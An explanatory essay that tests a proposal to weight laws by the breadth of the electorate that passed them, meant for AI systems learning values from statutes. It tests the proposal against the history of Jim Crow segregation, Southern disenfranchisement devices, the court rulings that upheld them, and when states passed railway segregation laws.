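# Jim Crow laws and the proposal to weight legislation by the breadth of the electorate behind it

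## What does it mean to weight a law by the breadth of its electorate?

Franchise-breadth weighting gives a law more weight when a larger share of the adults living under it could vote for the people who made it. (The franchise is the right to vote.) The rule addresses a problem with treating law as a record of what a society values. The problem has become a practical one because some researchers propose that AI systems should learn human values from law, reasoning that legislators answer to voters and so statutes reflect what voters care about. Jim Crow laws, the segregation laws of the American South, were also valid law, passed by elected legislatures and enforced by courts for decades, but those legislatures answered to only some of the people they governed.

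During Reconstruction, from 1865 to 1877, the federal government remade the governments of the Southern states defeated in the Civil War. In 1865 and 1866, those states passed the Black Codes, laws that restricted the freedom of people just released from slavery. Congress then set new terms for the states, and Black men gained the vote.

Jim Crow laws were state and local laws, mainly Southern, that separated or subordinated people by race in schools, on trains, in marriage and in much else, from the end of Reconstruction to the 1960s. During part of that period, Southern states disenfranchised most Black citizens, taking away their vote through law, fraud, violence and biased administration. Whether the weighting works depends a good deal on the timing of the Jim Crow laws relative to disenfranchisement.

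### Learning values from statutes

*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2022) addresses a problem in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want. Nobody can write down in advance how good or bad every action would be in every situation. Lawyers have faced a similar problem for centuries, since the parties to a contract cannot foresee every contingency and legislators cannot predict every case. Nay wants AI developers to learn from how both contracts and legislation handle it. Contracts, and broad standards such as a trustee's duty of loyalty, can help one person convey to one system what that person wants. Public law supplies a regularly updated record of what society as a whole does not want done. Jim Crow laws are a problem for the public-law part of the proposal.

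Nay draws on the legal scholar Richard McAdams to explain why a statute would carry information about values. Legislators who misjudge public opinion risk their jobs, so they have a reason to find out what people think and to weigh polls against each other. A statute is then something like a summary of the polls. On this view, a ban on firing gay workers suggests that many citizens disapprove of such firings, and a ban on using a phone while driving suggests that they think it dangerous. Some laws carry almost no information about values, such as the rule about which side of the road to drive on, because they only keep traffic orderly.

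Nay prefers statutes to opinion polls because polls skip local questions and their results change with the wording. He also prefers statutes to ethical theory because philosophers have not agreed on a theory, and there is no public procedure for choosing one or revising the choice later.

The argument that statutes reflect public opinion depends on legislators fearing they will lose the next election, and they have that fear only toward people who can vote. If a third of adults cannot vote, a statute reflects only the opinions of the other two-thirds. Nay acknowledges the general problem that law partly reflects who happened to hold power and is an imperfect sum of what citizens want. He calls for research on weighting laws by their "estimated expressive power", and suggests that newer laws may reflect current opinion better. He also suggests that an estimate should consider whether a law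 expresses the views of historically marginalised groups, and how past injustice keeps some areas of law from catching up with what people now think.

Nay also posted the argument online. One reader thought it addressed the wrong problem, because an advanced system will understand what people want well enough and the hard part is getting it to care. That may be right, but it doesn't settle how well law records values. The same reader also objected, more relevantly to Jim Crow, that law is not always humane or just, differs between countries and even between neighbouring states, and is at best a partial expression of values, so a system might as well learn from fiction and direct observation too. Nay answered that nobody had claimed law was always just, only that no other synthesis of human values could win comparable public acceptance. The reader replied that Nay was crediting existing law,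 which is all developers have, with the merits of an idealised democratic law. Another reader objected that law omits some values, giving the example that it is legal to make a child cry.

The point about idealised law seems to me the one that matters most here, in the sense that the historical record can test it.

Franchise-breadth weighting is an attempt to save the proposal while accepting that objection. It starts with existing law and gives less weight to any law that came from a narrow electorate.

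### Authority and evidence

An AI system can also treat law as something to obey. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) defines a law-following AI as a system designed to refuse illegal actions even when the person directing it commands them. Such a system would refuse to commit extortion because extortion is a crime, whatever a survey might find about attitudes to it.

A law's authority is its claim to be obeyed, and its value as evidence is the information it carries about what people value. A law often has much more of one than the other. A repealed statute has no authority, yet a historian can learn a great deal from it. The rule about which side of the road to drive on has full authority but hardly any value as evidence. In 1910 a Southern court would have enforced a railway segregation statute as binding law. As evidence, the same statute revealed something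 about what voters wanted or would put up with, but very little about the wishes of the Black passengers it sent to another car.

Jim Crow laws are a hard case for two arguments that AI should follow the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, hold that democratically enacted laws are a much more legitimate source of constraints on AI than moral principles from outside the law. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, also rely on the legitimacy of rules made by institutions in democratic societies, though they treat compliance with law as a floor and expect other safeguards on top of it. Neither argument obviously covers a statute from a legislature that most Black adults had no part in choosing. Supporters of law-following AI don't have to defend obedience to every law, however. O'Keefe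 (2022), in *Law-Following AI 1*, limits the idea to "some defined set" of human rules but leaves open how to choose the set, and the breadth of the electorate behind each law is one possible criterion.

Fractional weights work better for evidence, which an analyst can trust to varying degrees, than for legal authority, because a driver cannot obey three-tenths of a speed limit. For the weighting to affect a law's authority, it needs either a threshold below which the law stops binding or a rule that the law with the broader electorate takes precedence when two laws conflict.

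Even as evidence, the size of an electorate is only a proxy for how well it represents the population. A good national survey may question a thousand people out of many millions and still come close to the truth, because the people it missed resemble the people it reached. Disenfranchisement deliberately excludes people who differ from those allowed to vote. The weighting therefore assumes that a small electorate is usually also unrepresentative, which is plausible for the Jim Crow South but not necessarily true elsewhere.

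### The formula

Nay stops short of a formula. The simplest one that captures the idea is a fraction, offered here as a reconstruction for testing and not as anyone's published proposal:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{E}{A}$$

$A$ is the number of adults the law governs. $E$ is the size of the enacting electorate, meaning the people who could vote in the election for the legislature or convention that passed the law. The weight ranges from 0, if nobody could vote, to 1, if every governed adult could.

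"Could vote" has at least three readings. Formal breadth counts the adults whom the written law allowed to vote. Registered breadth counts those on the voter rolls. Effective breadth counts those whose votes officials counted. Each is a share of the same $A$.

An invented state has 1,000 adults, 600 white and 400 Black, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. The written law lets men vote if they are citizens and not in prison. Of the 1,000 adults, 480 qualify, so formal breadth is 0.48. Registrars turn away most Black applicants, leaving 290 men on the rolls, 270 white and 20 Black, and registered breadth is 0.29. On election day, officials count the votes of 190 white men and 10 Black men, so effective breadth is 0.20.

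| Reading of $E$ | People in $E$ | Weight if $A$ is all 1,000 adults | Weight if $A$ is the 500 men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 480 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Registered | 290 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Effective | 200 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

So one election in one state yields anything from 0.20 to 0.96, depending on definitions.

Formal breadth is the easiest figure to recover from old statute books, but also the easiest to manipulate. It stays the same when a registrar cheats or a mob blocks the polling place. It is also hard to determine when the law requires a literacy test, because the text does not show how many people could pass.

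Registered breadth reflects whom the registrar kept off the rolls, but old rolls can include people who had died or moved away, and people too frightened to vote. Effective breadth accounts for intimidation and discarded ballots, but it also falls when people choose to stay at home. Suppose a neighbouring state of the same size keeps nobody from the polls because of race, but only one candidate stands and 200 of its 480 eligible men vote. Its effective breadth is also 0.20. Ballot stuffing causes the opposite error by adding votes that no one cast to the official count. A fair historical test should use all three readings wherever the figures survive.

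### What the fraction hides

Nay, drawing on the researcher Seth Baum, lists "standing", or whose views to include, among the choices that any method of combining people's values requires. In the formula, $A$ reflects that choice.

Including women in $A$ changes the scores most. Most American states denied women the vote until the Nineteenth Amendment of 1920. If $A$ includes them, a law from an all-male electorate can score only about one half at best, even if every man could vote. Jim Crow laws and most other American legislation of the nineteenth century then fall in the lower half of the scale. Leaving women out, as the last column of the table does, restores the contrast between Jim Crow laws and the rest, but it builds an exclusion into a rule meant to detect exclusions. Since women lived under these laws, it is more defensible to count them and accept the lower scores.

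Non-citizens and prisoners usually affect the total less. Removing the 20 disqualified men from the invented state's $A$ raises its formal breadth only from 0.48 to 0.49. But an immigration act or a prison code affects these groups most, so a definition of $A$ that omits them would give such a law too high a score.

The fraction also measures how many people could vote, but not which people. If the invented state extended the vote to white women and 260 of them registered, the rolls would grow from 290 names to 550 and registered breadth would nearly double, to 0.55, but there would still be 20 Black voters. A segregation law passed the year after this change would carry almost twice the weight of one passed the year before it, though nothing had changed for the people it burdened. A rival rule, the burdened-group test, avoids this problem because it depends on whether the people a law burdens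 could vote for the legislators who passed it.

For the same reason, the formula cannot separate good laws from bad ones within a single legislature. If a legislature segregates railway cars and founds a public health board in the same session, and both laws govern the whole state, they receive the same weight. The formula can only separate laws passed by legislatures with different electorates.

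Nay wants AI systems to learn from court opinions and agency regulations as well as statutes, but the fraction does not directly apply to rules that judges built up case by case, because no electorate enacted them. Old statutes raise another problem, since a later and broader electorate may have left them in force. That might reflect endorsement or neglect, but the basic formula does not account for it because the weight is fixed at the date of enactment.

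On a sliding scale, a law at 0.29 counts for a little under a third of a law at 1. A segregation law at 0.29 still counts in favour of segregation, because a lower weight shrinks a piece of evidence without reversing it. If ten states each passed a segregation law at 0.29, and two states with a full franchise each passed a law against segregation, adding up the weights would give 2.9 for segregation and 2 against.

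A cut-off avoids that result by ignoring every law whose breadth is below a threshold, but the outcome then depends heavily on the threshold chosen. At 0.5, with women included in $A$, the invented state's laws fail on every reading, as would those of almost any all-male electorate. At 0.4, they pass on formal breadth and fail on the other two readings.

### What would count as passing

To pass the historical test, the weighting must give low scores to Jim Crow laws but not to laws that people now widely approve of. Without the second requirement, a rule could pass by marking down everything enacted before 1965, which would include nearly all Jim Crow laws but also the abolition of slavery and the beginnings of public schooling.

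The theory does not set a number for how low segregation laws should score, so they should be compared with approved laws, and should score clearly below them under the same reading of $E$ and the same definition of $A$. Almost any rule would pass if the reading could be chosen afterwards for each law.

The test assumes that segregation was wrong. This may look circular, but checking a measure against settled cases is an ordinary way to find out whether it works, and people would want the weighting mainly for laws whose merits are still in dispute. In that check, the dates of the laws matter as much as voter totals. If a legislature passed a segregation law while large numbers of Black men were still voting, the formula would score that law about as high as any other law from the same electorate.

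## How did Southern states remove Black voters, and what did the courts say?

White Southerners first removed Black voters through violence and fraud at elections, and later wrote the exclusion into law. Jones, Troesken and Walsh (2025) used county-level voting data to study how turnout responded to ballot-box manipulation and to changes in the law. Violence and fraud did not narrow the electorate on paper. In 1885, a Black man in Mississippi had the same legal right to vote as his white neighbour.

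Historians disagree about how much the laws reduced Black voting, a debate that *A Poll Tax by Any Other Name* reviews. V. O. Key argued in 1949 that the laws mostly confirmed an exclusion that had already happened. J. Morgan Kousser argued in 1974 that white Southerners could not have kept Black people from the polls without them. The answer probably differs by state. Few Black Mississippians were still voting by the late 1880s, which fits Key's view, but Louisiana still had about 130,000 Black men on its rolls in 1897, which fits Kousser's better.

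### How each device worked

Much of the early violence was open and organised. At Colfax, Louisiana, 59 Black and two white people died in 1873, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana in *United States v. State of Louisiana* (1963). Armed members of the White League, a white-supremacist organisation, policed the state's polls in 1876. Three years later, gunmen forced Black members of a parish governing body to resign, according to *The Louisiana Story*. Cresswell (2023) recounts in *Mississippi Constitution Disfranchises Black Voters* that Mississippi's Democrats used threats, violence and fraud in the mid-1870s, and that very few Black men held office there after 1875.

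Violence and fraud had to be repeated at every election and risked bringing back federal troops. Some white politicians also disliked how these methods affected their own elections. The chairman of Alabama's 1901 convention, quoted by the history site Bunk, admitted to disenfranchising Black men "in the past by doubtful methods" and promised to do it by law from then on.

The poll tax was a flat tax on each man, who had to pay it to vote. Mississippi charged $2 a year, which counties could raise to $3. A voter had to have paid all his taxes for the two previous years by 1 February of the election year, and had to bring proof to the polls in November. Tenant farmers often earned less than $50 a year in cash. Georgia's poll tax had kept half of the state's Black voters from voting by 1888, according to the Tennessee State Library and Archives' *Jim Crow and Disfranchisement of Southern Blacks*.

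Literacy tests began indirectly. A University of Michigan history of these devices describes South Carolina's "eight-box" law of 1882, which gave each office its own ballot box. Officials threw out any ballot in the wrong box and kept shuffling the boxes, so a friend who could read could not help a man by putting his ballots in order beforehand. Mississippi's constitution of 1890 made the test explicit, but its "understanding" clause let a man who could not read a section of the state constitution qualify if he understood it when someone read it to him, or gave a "reasonable interpretation". Since the registrar chose the section and judged the answer, he could pass an illiterate white man and fail a Black schoolteacher. Cresswell describes the clause as a deliberate loophole for illiterate whites, but also lists a 1972 study by James H. Stone arguing that registrars did not apply it with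 gross unfairness in 1892 and that the poll tax caused most of the disenfranchisement.

Residence rules kept people who had recently moved from voting. Mississippi's 1869 constitution required six months in the state and one month in the county. The 1890 constitution required two years in the state and one year in the election district, so a tenant who moved to a farm in another district lost his vote for a year. Ministers needed only six months in the district. The convention also chose its disqualifying crimes carefully. Men convicted of theft, arson or obtaining money under false pretences lost the vote, but those convicted of robbery or murder did not.

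The grandfather clause protected white men from tests meant for Black men. Louisiana's constitution of 1898 set educational and property tests, then exempted any man who had been entitled to vote on or before 1 January 1867, and his sons and grandsons. Almost no Black man in Louisiana could vote then. The franchise article in the Mississippi Department of Archives and History's *The Mississippi Constitution of 1890 as originally adopted* contains no grandfather clause, although Mississippi is often credited with one. Louisiana's delegates invented the device eight years later, after rejecting Mississippi's understanding clause as "based on fraud".

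In the white primary, the Democratic Party allowed only white people to vote on its candidates. The Democrat nearly always won the general election, so a Black man who managed to register could vote only after the primary had, in most cases, decided the winner.

| Year | State | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1877 | Georgia | Expanded poll tax, first levied in 1871 |
| 1882 | South Carolina | Eight-box law |
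| 1889 | Florida | Poll tax and separate ballot boxes |
| 1889–90 | Tennessee | Secret ballot, then a statewide poll tax |
| 1890 | Mississippi | Constitution with poll tax, literacy or understanding test, and longer residence |
| 1891–92 | Arkansas | Secret ballot, then a poll tax |
| 1895 | South Carolina | Constitution with literacy or property test and poll tax |
| 1898 | Louisiana | Constitution with educational and property tests and grandfather clause |
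| 1900 | North Carolina | Literacy test, poll tax and grandfather clause |
| 1901 | Alabama | Constitution with literacy test, poll tax and exemptions for veterans and their descendants |
| 1902 | Virginia | Constitution with poll tax and understanding test |
| 1902 | Texas | Poll tax |
| 1908 | Georgia | Literacy and property tests, with exemptions for veterans and their descendants |
| 1910 | Oklahoma | Literacy test with grandfather clause |

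The secret ballot belongs in the table because it also tested literacy, since voters had to read the ballot alone. In Tennessee, turnout fell from 78 to 50 per cent as soon as the law took effect. The state let a man who could not read get help if he had voted in 1857, when Black men could not vote.

### Mississippi's convention

Mississippi's white leaders disagreed about whether to call a constitutional convention. Senator Edward Walthall expected any attempt to remove Black voters to violate the Fifteenth Amendment, which had forbidden states to deny the vote on account of race since 1870. He also expected it to bring back federal intervention. Senator James George thought doing nothing was more dangerous because Black voting could revive. The governor vetoed a convention bill in 1888, but his successor signed another in 1890.

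Voters elected 134 delegates on 29 July 1890. The constitution of 1869 was still in force, so every adult male citizen who met its short residence rule and had no disqualifying conviction could legally vote. But the Republican Party, which most Black voters supported, was too weak to run a statewide slate. Marsh Cook, the white Republican candidate in Jasper County, was assassinated as he rode alone on a country road. Nearly all the delegates elected were white Democrats. The only Black delegate was Isaiah Montgomery, an entrepreneur from Bolivar County.

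Facing History & Ourselves' *Quotes from the Mississippi Constitutional Convention 1890* includes this statement of purpose from the convention's president, Solomon Calhoon: "We came here to exclude the Negro. Nothing short of this." Montgomery voted for the new suffrage rules. He told the convention that Black political activity had often provoked white violence, and that he hoped in time race relations would improve and more Black men would be allowed to vote. His vote is weak evidence of what Black Mississippians wanted, given the conditions under which he and the other delegates had been elected.

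Only eight delegates voted against Mississippi's finished constitution, and the convention put it into force without a popular vote. In *Sproule v. Fredericks* (1892), a litigant argued that the lack of a popular vote made it invalid. The Mississippi Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a convention was a sovereign body exercising powers that "the whole electoral body" had delegated to it. The court also rejected an argument that the new suffrage rules violated the act of Congress readmitting Mississippi to the Union in 1870. It held that a readmitted state had the same power over the franchise as any other state.

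The convention that ended Black voting in Mississippi scores about as high on formal breadth as is possible with an all-male electorate, but it would score much lower on effective breadth.

After the new registration of 1892, the rolls held about 70,000 white men and 9,000 Black men. The Center for History and New Media's *One Vote Less* reports that fewer than 9,000 of 147,000 Black people of voting age were registered, or about 6 per cent. The 147,000 must be men only, because the state had about 1.3 million people, 57 per cent of them Black. Including Black women would lower the share to about 3 per cent. The state had fewer than 190,000 Black men of voting age, so Black registration cannot have fallen from that number, although some accounts say it did and the figure also appears in a court motion of 1896.

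### Louisiana's rolls

Louisiana's drop in Black voters was larger in absolute numbers and is easier to date. The first, second and last rows below come from the federal court's 1963 opinion, and the third comes from *The Louisiana Story*.

| Date | Black voters registered | White voters registered |
|---|---|---|
| 1888 | 127,923 | 126,884 |
| 1 January 1897 | 130,344 | 164,088 |
| 1 January 1898 | 12,902 | 74,133 |
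| 17 March 1900 | 5,320 | 125,437 |

Accounts usually say that Black voter registration in Louisiana fell from 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904 or 1905. The first figure is from a count on 1 January 1897, so 1896 is close enough. The Center for History and New Media dates the second figure to "by 1904". Accounts that say 1905 repeat the same number, presumably from the same count, so 1904 is the better date. By 1910 the total was 730, less than half of one per cent of adult Black men. The Louisiana history site 64 Parishes puts the low point at 598 in 1922.

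By the count of January 1898, before the constitutional convention opened on 8 February, Black registration had already fallen by nine-tenths. This makes it hard to accept the federal court's view, based on comparing 1897 with 1900, that the grandfather clause caused the fall. White registration had more than halved in the same year, which suggests that the state had made everyone register again. The grandfather clause seems to have mattered more for white men, some 51,000 of whom returned to the rolls over the next two years, while Black registration fell by another 7,600.

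The 130,000 on the earlier roll did not all vote freely either. Governor Murphy Foster ran for re-election in 1896 on a white-supremacy platform and won his heaviest majorities in the parishes with the most Black registrants. That is hard to explain without bought, coerced or invented votes, so the breadth of the registered electorate overstates Black political power in Louisiana even before Black registration collapsed.

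Louisiana did not put its new constitution to a popular vote, but Alabama did in 1901. Alabama Bicentennial Park's *Constitutional Convention of 1901* recounts that white officials in majority-Black counties reported that their residents had voted overwhelmingly to disenfranchise themselves. Computing effective breadth from the official totals would wrongly count those invented votes as consent. More than 180,000 Black men had been eligible to vote in 1900, and only 2,980 got onto the new rolls.

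### Ratliff and Williams

In *Ratliff v. Beale* (1896), the Mississippi Supreme Court ruled that a sheriff could not seize a household item from Ambus Beale to collect an unpaid poll tax. State law exempted such goods from ordinary taxation, and the court held that the exemption covered the poll tax too. Chief Justice Cooper based this reading on the tax's purpose. He wrote that the convention had "swept the circle of expedients" to keep Black people from voting. Since the federal constitution prevented it from discriminating against Black people by name, it had discriminated against what Cooper took to be their characteristics, such as poverty and frequent moves. He considered the poll tax primarily "a clog upon the franchise" and only incidentally a source of revenue. If sheriffs could force people to pay, more people would qualify to vote, and the tax would fail in its main purpose.

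Cooper did not object to any of this. He thought a white minority had been ruling by illegal means and that the convention had found a legal way for it to continue. But a state's highest court had now put the discriminatory purpose on record, and lawyers for Black defendants could cite it.

Henry Williams was one of those defendants. An all-white grand jury in Washington County, Mississippi, indicted him for murder in June 1896, and an all-white trial jury convicted him. The judge sentenced him to hang. Jurors had to be qualified voters, so Williams's lawyer, Cornelius Jones, argued that the rules removing Black voters had also removed Black jurors, denying Williams equal protection under the Fourteenth Amendment. Jones pointed out in his motion that only one of the 134 delegates had been Black and that the people had never voted on the constitution.

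The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument in *Williams v. Mississippi* (1898). Justice McKenna began by noting that the text of the suffrage rules did not mention race. Williams did not contend that it did, but objected to the discretion the rules gave officials.

McKenna quoted Ratliff at length, changing "circle" to "field", and concluded that "nothing tangible can be deduced from this". He read it as saying that the convention had taken advantage of alleged weaknesses by means the federal constitution allowed. He reasoned that the rules also applied to white men with the same weaknesses, and that anyone could meet them by paying taxes and staying out of trouble. The Court had "no concern" with the convention's purpose unless the laws themselves or the officials applying them carried it out. To prove that officials had done so, Williams needed to show how, but he had made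 only a general allegation. McKenna added that, according to the state court, jurors did not come from lists that election officers supplied.

Yick Wo v. Hopkins (1886) seemed to help Williams. In that case the Court had struck down San Francisco's rules requiring the consent of the city's supervisors to run a laundry in a wooden building. The rules did not mention race, but the supervisors had refused all the Chinese owners who applied, about 200, and granted every other request but one. McKenna distinguished the case because the laundry owners had proved how officials used their discretion, whereas nobody had shown that the administration of Mississippi's rules "was evil, only that evil was possible under them".

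The distinction has some merit as a point about pleading. Jones's affidavits repeated the motion and gave no tally of whom registrars had accepted and refused. But there was a count of 9,000 Black registrants in a state with a Black majority, and the Court could have asked what, other than discrimination, would produce that result. According to Dickinson College's *Williams v. Mississippi*, the historian Michael Klarman says the justices set a standard of proof that no Black litigant of the time could have met. He also doubts that the ruling changed much, since several states had already disenfranchised Black voters and others would have done so anyway. The University of Central Florida's *Limiting the Right to Vote* treats the decision as more important, saying it cleared other states to copy Mississippi. The dates in the table are consistent with both views.

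### Giles v. Harris

Five years later, Jackson Giles, a Black resident of Montgomery, Alabama, brought the Court a much more direct claim. He had helped found the Colored Men's Suffrage Association of Alabama to pay for the case, according to Talking Points Memo's *Today's Voter Suppression Tactics Have a 150 Year History*. He sued the registrars on behalf of himself and more than 5,000 other Black men they had refused to register. He alleged that the state's whole registration scheme was a fraud on the federal constitution, and asked for an order putting him on the rolls.

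The Court refused by six votes to three. *American Constitutionalism*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, reprints the main parts of Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's opinion. Holmes reasoned first that if the scheme was void, as Giles claimed, ordering officials to add his name to the list would make the Court a party to the fraud. Giles had no case if the scheme was valid, and Holmes declined to decide whether it was. Second, if most white Alabamians intended to keep Black people from voting, "a name on a piece of paper will not defeat them", and the Court was not prepared to supervise elections. Holmes concluded that any remedy beyond damages for an individual had to come from the people of Alabama or the political branches in Washington.

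Williams had lost partly because his allegations of fraud were too thin. Giles made them in full, and Holmes accepted them for the sake of argument, but this meant Giles was asking to join a list he himself had called void. Justice Brewer, dissenting, answered more simply that a qualified citizen whom officials wrongly refuse to register is entitled to a remedy, however many others they refuse. Holmes's alternative, relief from "the people of Alabama," was hardly a remedy, since the people who could still vote were those left after men like Giles had been removed.

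### Whom to count

These rulings matter for the denominator of the weighting formula, $A$, which counts the adults whom a law governs. If $A$ counted only people whom the courts accepted as lawful voters, Mississippi's registered breadth under its 1890 constitution would have been exactly 1. Section 249 of that constitution made registration a necessary qualification for voting, so everyone with a lawful right to vote was on the rolls. The state's judges upheld the constitution in 1892, and the U.S. Supreme Court left it standing in 1898.

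Registered breadth for the same 79,000 names varies greatly with the denominator. Cresswell estimates that the new rules disenfranchised about 52,000 white men, which implies about 122,000 white men in all. Adding the 147,000 Black men of voting age gives a denominator of 269,000 and a registered breadth of 0.29. Including women, assuming there were about as many women as men, lowers it to roughly 0.15.

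| People counted in $A$ | Registered breadth, Mississippi, 1892 |
|---|---|
| Lawfully qualified voters | 1.00 |
| All men of voting age | 0.29 |
| All adults, women included | about 0.15 |

A weighting that relies on the courts of the time therefore fails completely in the case it was designed for. The electorate has to be measured as a share of all governed adults, whatever the law said about their right to vote.

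### How the devices fell

The Supreme Court struck down the grandfather clause first, ruling against Oklahoma's version in Guinn v. United States (1915). Chief Justice Edward White, who wrote the opinion, was a Louisianan who had fought on the White League's side in a street battle in New Orleans in 1874. In 1921, Louisiana replaced its own clause with Mississippi's understanding test. The suffrage committee met in secret and kept no minutes because its chairman thought some of the discussion might be better left unrecorded.

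Louisiana's registrars hardly used the new test for thirty years, because the white primary made it unnecessary. The Supreme Court ended the white primary in Smith v. Allwright (1944), and Black registration in Louisiana rose from 1,029 that year to 161,410 in 1956. Segregationist groups called Citizens' Councils then had Black voters struck from the rolls in several parishes, and state officials urged registrars to start using the test. In the 21 parishes that used it, Black registration fell from 25,361 to 10,351 by August 1962, while white registration barely changed.

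In 1963 a federal court in Louisiana barred the test. Judge John Minor Wisdom treated the history and purpose of a racially neutral rule as evidence against it, which McKenna had declined to do. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the decision in Louisiana v. United States (1965).

Case-by-case litigation was slow, and registrars could switch to a new test when they lost. In the Voting Rights Act of 6 August 1965, Congress suspended literacy tests in the states and counties where they had done the most harm and allowed federal officials to register voters. By the summer of 1966, according to the Voter Education Project (1966), 52 per cent of Black adults in eleven Southern states were registered, against 70 per cent of white adults. Mississippi had the lowest Black registration rate, at 33 per cent, but that was already several times its level after 1892. Also in 1966, the Supreme Court struck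 down poll taxes in state elections.

Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act bars racial discrimination in voting rules, including the drawing of electoral districts. In 1982 Congress amended it so that plaintiffs could win by showing that a rule gave minority voters less opportunity to elect the candidates they preferred, without proving that anyone intended to discriminate. On 29 April 2026, in Louisiana v. Callais, the Supreme Court voted six to three to narrow Section 2. Louisiana, whose population is about a third Black, had drawn a second majority-Black district among its six after losing an earlier court case. NPR's *Supreme Court calls Louisiana's House map an 'unconstitutional racial gerrymander'* (2026) reported that Justice Samuel Alito wrote that Section 2, "correctly understood", had never required the second district, so the state had no adequate justification for using race to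 draw it.

Under the new reading, a court can find a violation only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination, and a state may defend its map by citing partisan aims. Just Security's *Bang, Bang, Bang* (2026), a hostile analysis, argues that this makes Section 2 claims nearly impossible to win in partisan elections, because Black voters in these states mostly support Democrats and a legislature can say it targeted the party. Louisiana soon eliminated the second district, and Alabama and Tennessee also adopted new maps. In June the Court let Alabama use a map that a lower court had twice found intentionally discriminatory.

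Callais removed no one from the voter rolls, and the ban on literacy tests remains in force. Franchise-breadth weighting would miss the ruling's effects, because moving a district line changes neither the number of people who can vote nor the number of adults governed. For the same reason, it would miss part of what Mississippi did in 1890, when its convention also redistributed legislative seats. Chief Justice Cooper thought the redistribution had given white-majority counties control of the legislature that only a large population shift could end.

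## Which segregation laws came before Black voters were removed, and which came after?

Southern legislatures took up railway segregation one after another from 1887 to 1891. Seven of the eleven former Confederate states segregated railway passengers before they adopted their main measures against Black voting, and Arkansas did both in one session. The common assumption that electorates without Black voters passed the segregation laws is therefore mostly wrong for railway segregation. It is right for the Black Codes, which came before Black men could vote, and for most of the much larger body of segregation law passed from the late 1890s onward.

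### The Black Codes

In 1865 President Andrew Johnson let white Southerners set up new state governments, and only white men could vote for them. Within months the new legislatures began passing Black Codes. Mississippi's code let freed people own property and sue, but barred them from renting farmland outside towns. They had to have written proof of a home or job every January, and a worker who quit before a labour contract ended lost the wages already earned. The code also made marriage between Black and white people punishable by life imprisonment. Several states let Black witnesses testify only in cases that involved a Black person.

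Three states also had segregation laws for trains. In Florida, a Black passenger who entered a car reserved for white people, or a white passenger who entered a car reserved for Black people, could be sentenced to an hour in the pillory or up to 39 lashes. Mississippi barred Black passengers from white first-class cars unless they were travelling as servants to white women. Texas required railways to attach a car for freed people to every passenger train.

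Mack (1999), in *Law, Society, Identity and the Making of the Jim Crow South*, notes that state civil rights laws soon superseded these railway laws during Reconstruction. Once Black men were voting, Louisiana (1869) and Texas (1871) banned racial discrimination on public transport. The segregation laws of the 1880s were therefore new legislation, passed under different electorates from those of 1865.

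### The order of events in each state

Bans on interracial marriage usually came first, then separate schools, then separate transport, according to *State Legislation Concerning the Free Negro* (Johnson, 1919). Much of the marriage and school legislation dates from years when Black men could vote. Tennessee banned integrated schools in its constitution in 1870, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *On this day Mar 23, 1875*, three years after Black men there gained the vote. Mississippi required separate schools in 1878 and banned interracial marriage again in 1880. White legislators had precedents from before the Civil War for both kinds of law. Rail travel was less familiar, and strangers of both races now met on trains without settled rules about seating.

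The table sets the railway laws beside each state's main measures against Black voting.

| State | Law on separate railway cars | Main measures against Black voting |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | 1881 (ambiguous), 1891 (compulsory) | 1889–90 |
| Florida | 1887 (first class only) | 1889 |
| Mississippi | 1888 | 1890 |
| Texas | 1889 (optional), 1891 (compulsory) | 1902 |
| Louisiana | 1890 | 1898 |
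| Alabama | 1891 | 1901 |
| Arkansas | 1891 | 1891–92 |
| Georgia | 1891 | 1877, 1908 |
| South Carolina | 1898 | 1882, 1895 |
| North Carolina | 1899 | 1900 |
| Virginia | 1900 | 1902 |

Only South Carolina had clearly finished removing Black voters before it passed its segregation law. Georgia passed its law after its poll tax but before its literacy test. North Carolina and Virginia passed theirs late, but still before their new suffrage rules. North Carolina's Democrats, however, had won the legislature in 1898 with a white-supremacy campaign backed by armed men. Whether Tennessee segregated before or after removing Black voters depends on which of its laws counts as the segregation law.

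### Tennessee's ambiguous act

On 1 March 1875, Congress passed a Civil Rights Act guaranteeing equal access to inns, trains and theatres. Within a month, Tennessee responded with a statute known as Chapter 130. The state could not cancel the federal right, but it abolished its own common-law right of access, which judges had developed and which obliged innkeepers and railways to serve the public. Chapter 130 left owners free to turn people away but did not require them to segregate.

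The original bill claimed to apply regardless of race, but it identified the people owners could exclude by how tightly their hair curled and by their supposed descent from cannibals. Lauder reports in *Chapter 130 of the Acts of Tennessee, 1875* that the Judiciary Committee endorsed the bill's principles but toned down its language to avoid a legal fight with the federal government. Sampson Keeble of Nashville, the state's first Black legislator, had just finished his only term.

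The four Black Republicans in the 1881 legislature tried to repeal Chapter 130. They won over a few Democrats but lost by 31 votes to 29. A Black member then proposed a ban on racial discrimination by railways. The legislature instead passed an act "to prevent discrimination", aimed at railways that sold Black passengers first-class tickets and then put them in the second-class smoking car. The act required railways to give these passengers "separate cars, or portions of cars". Mack thinks it probably required only that Black passengers who paid for first class should get it, presumably in a segregated space. An 1882 amendment required railways to admit all first-class passengers to first-class cars, and its wording did not require separation. A Black legislator got the penalty raised from $100 to $300.

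The 1881 act, which many accounts call the first Jim Crow railway law, looks more like a poor compromise offered to Black legislators after the repeal failed. An article reposted by the blog Free North Carolina (2013) describes it that way and says that two of the four Black members voted against the act while the other two did not vote. The blog is a weak source for a roll call, but abstentions would fit an act that offered Black passengers some benefit.

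In practice, railways did not add first-class cars for Black passengers, and by the mid-1880s conductors were more determined than before to keep them in the smoking car. In September 1883 a conductor and two other men dragged Ida B. Wells out of the better coach. Wells, then a young teacher and later a famous campaigner against lynching, sued. She eventually lost in the state supreme court, which ruled in 1887 that the smoking car was a first-class car for Black passengers.

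Tennessee imposed strict segregation only in 1891, after disenfranchisement, and exempted nurses. According to the Tennessee State Library and Archives, voters elected twelve Black legislators between 1880 and 1888, but the assembly that passed the poll tax had none. A test that used 1881 as Tennessee's date would therefore wrongly attribute compulsory segregation to the electorate that existed before disenfranchisement.

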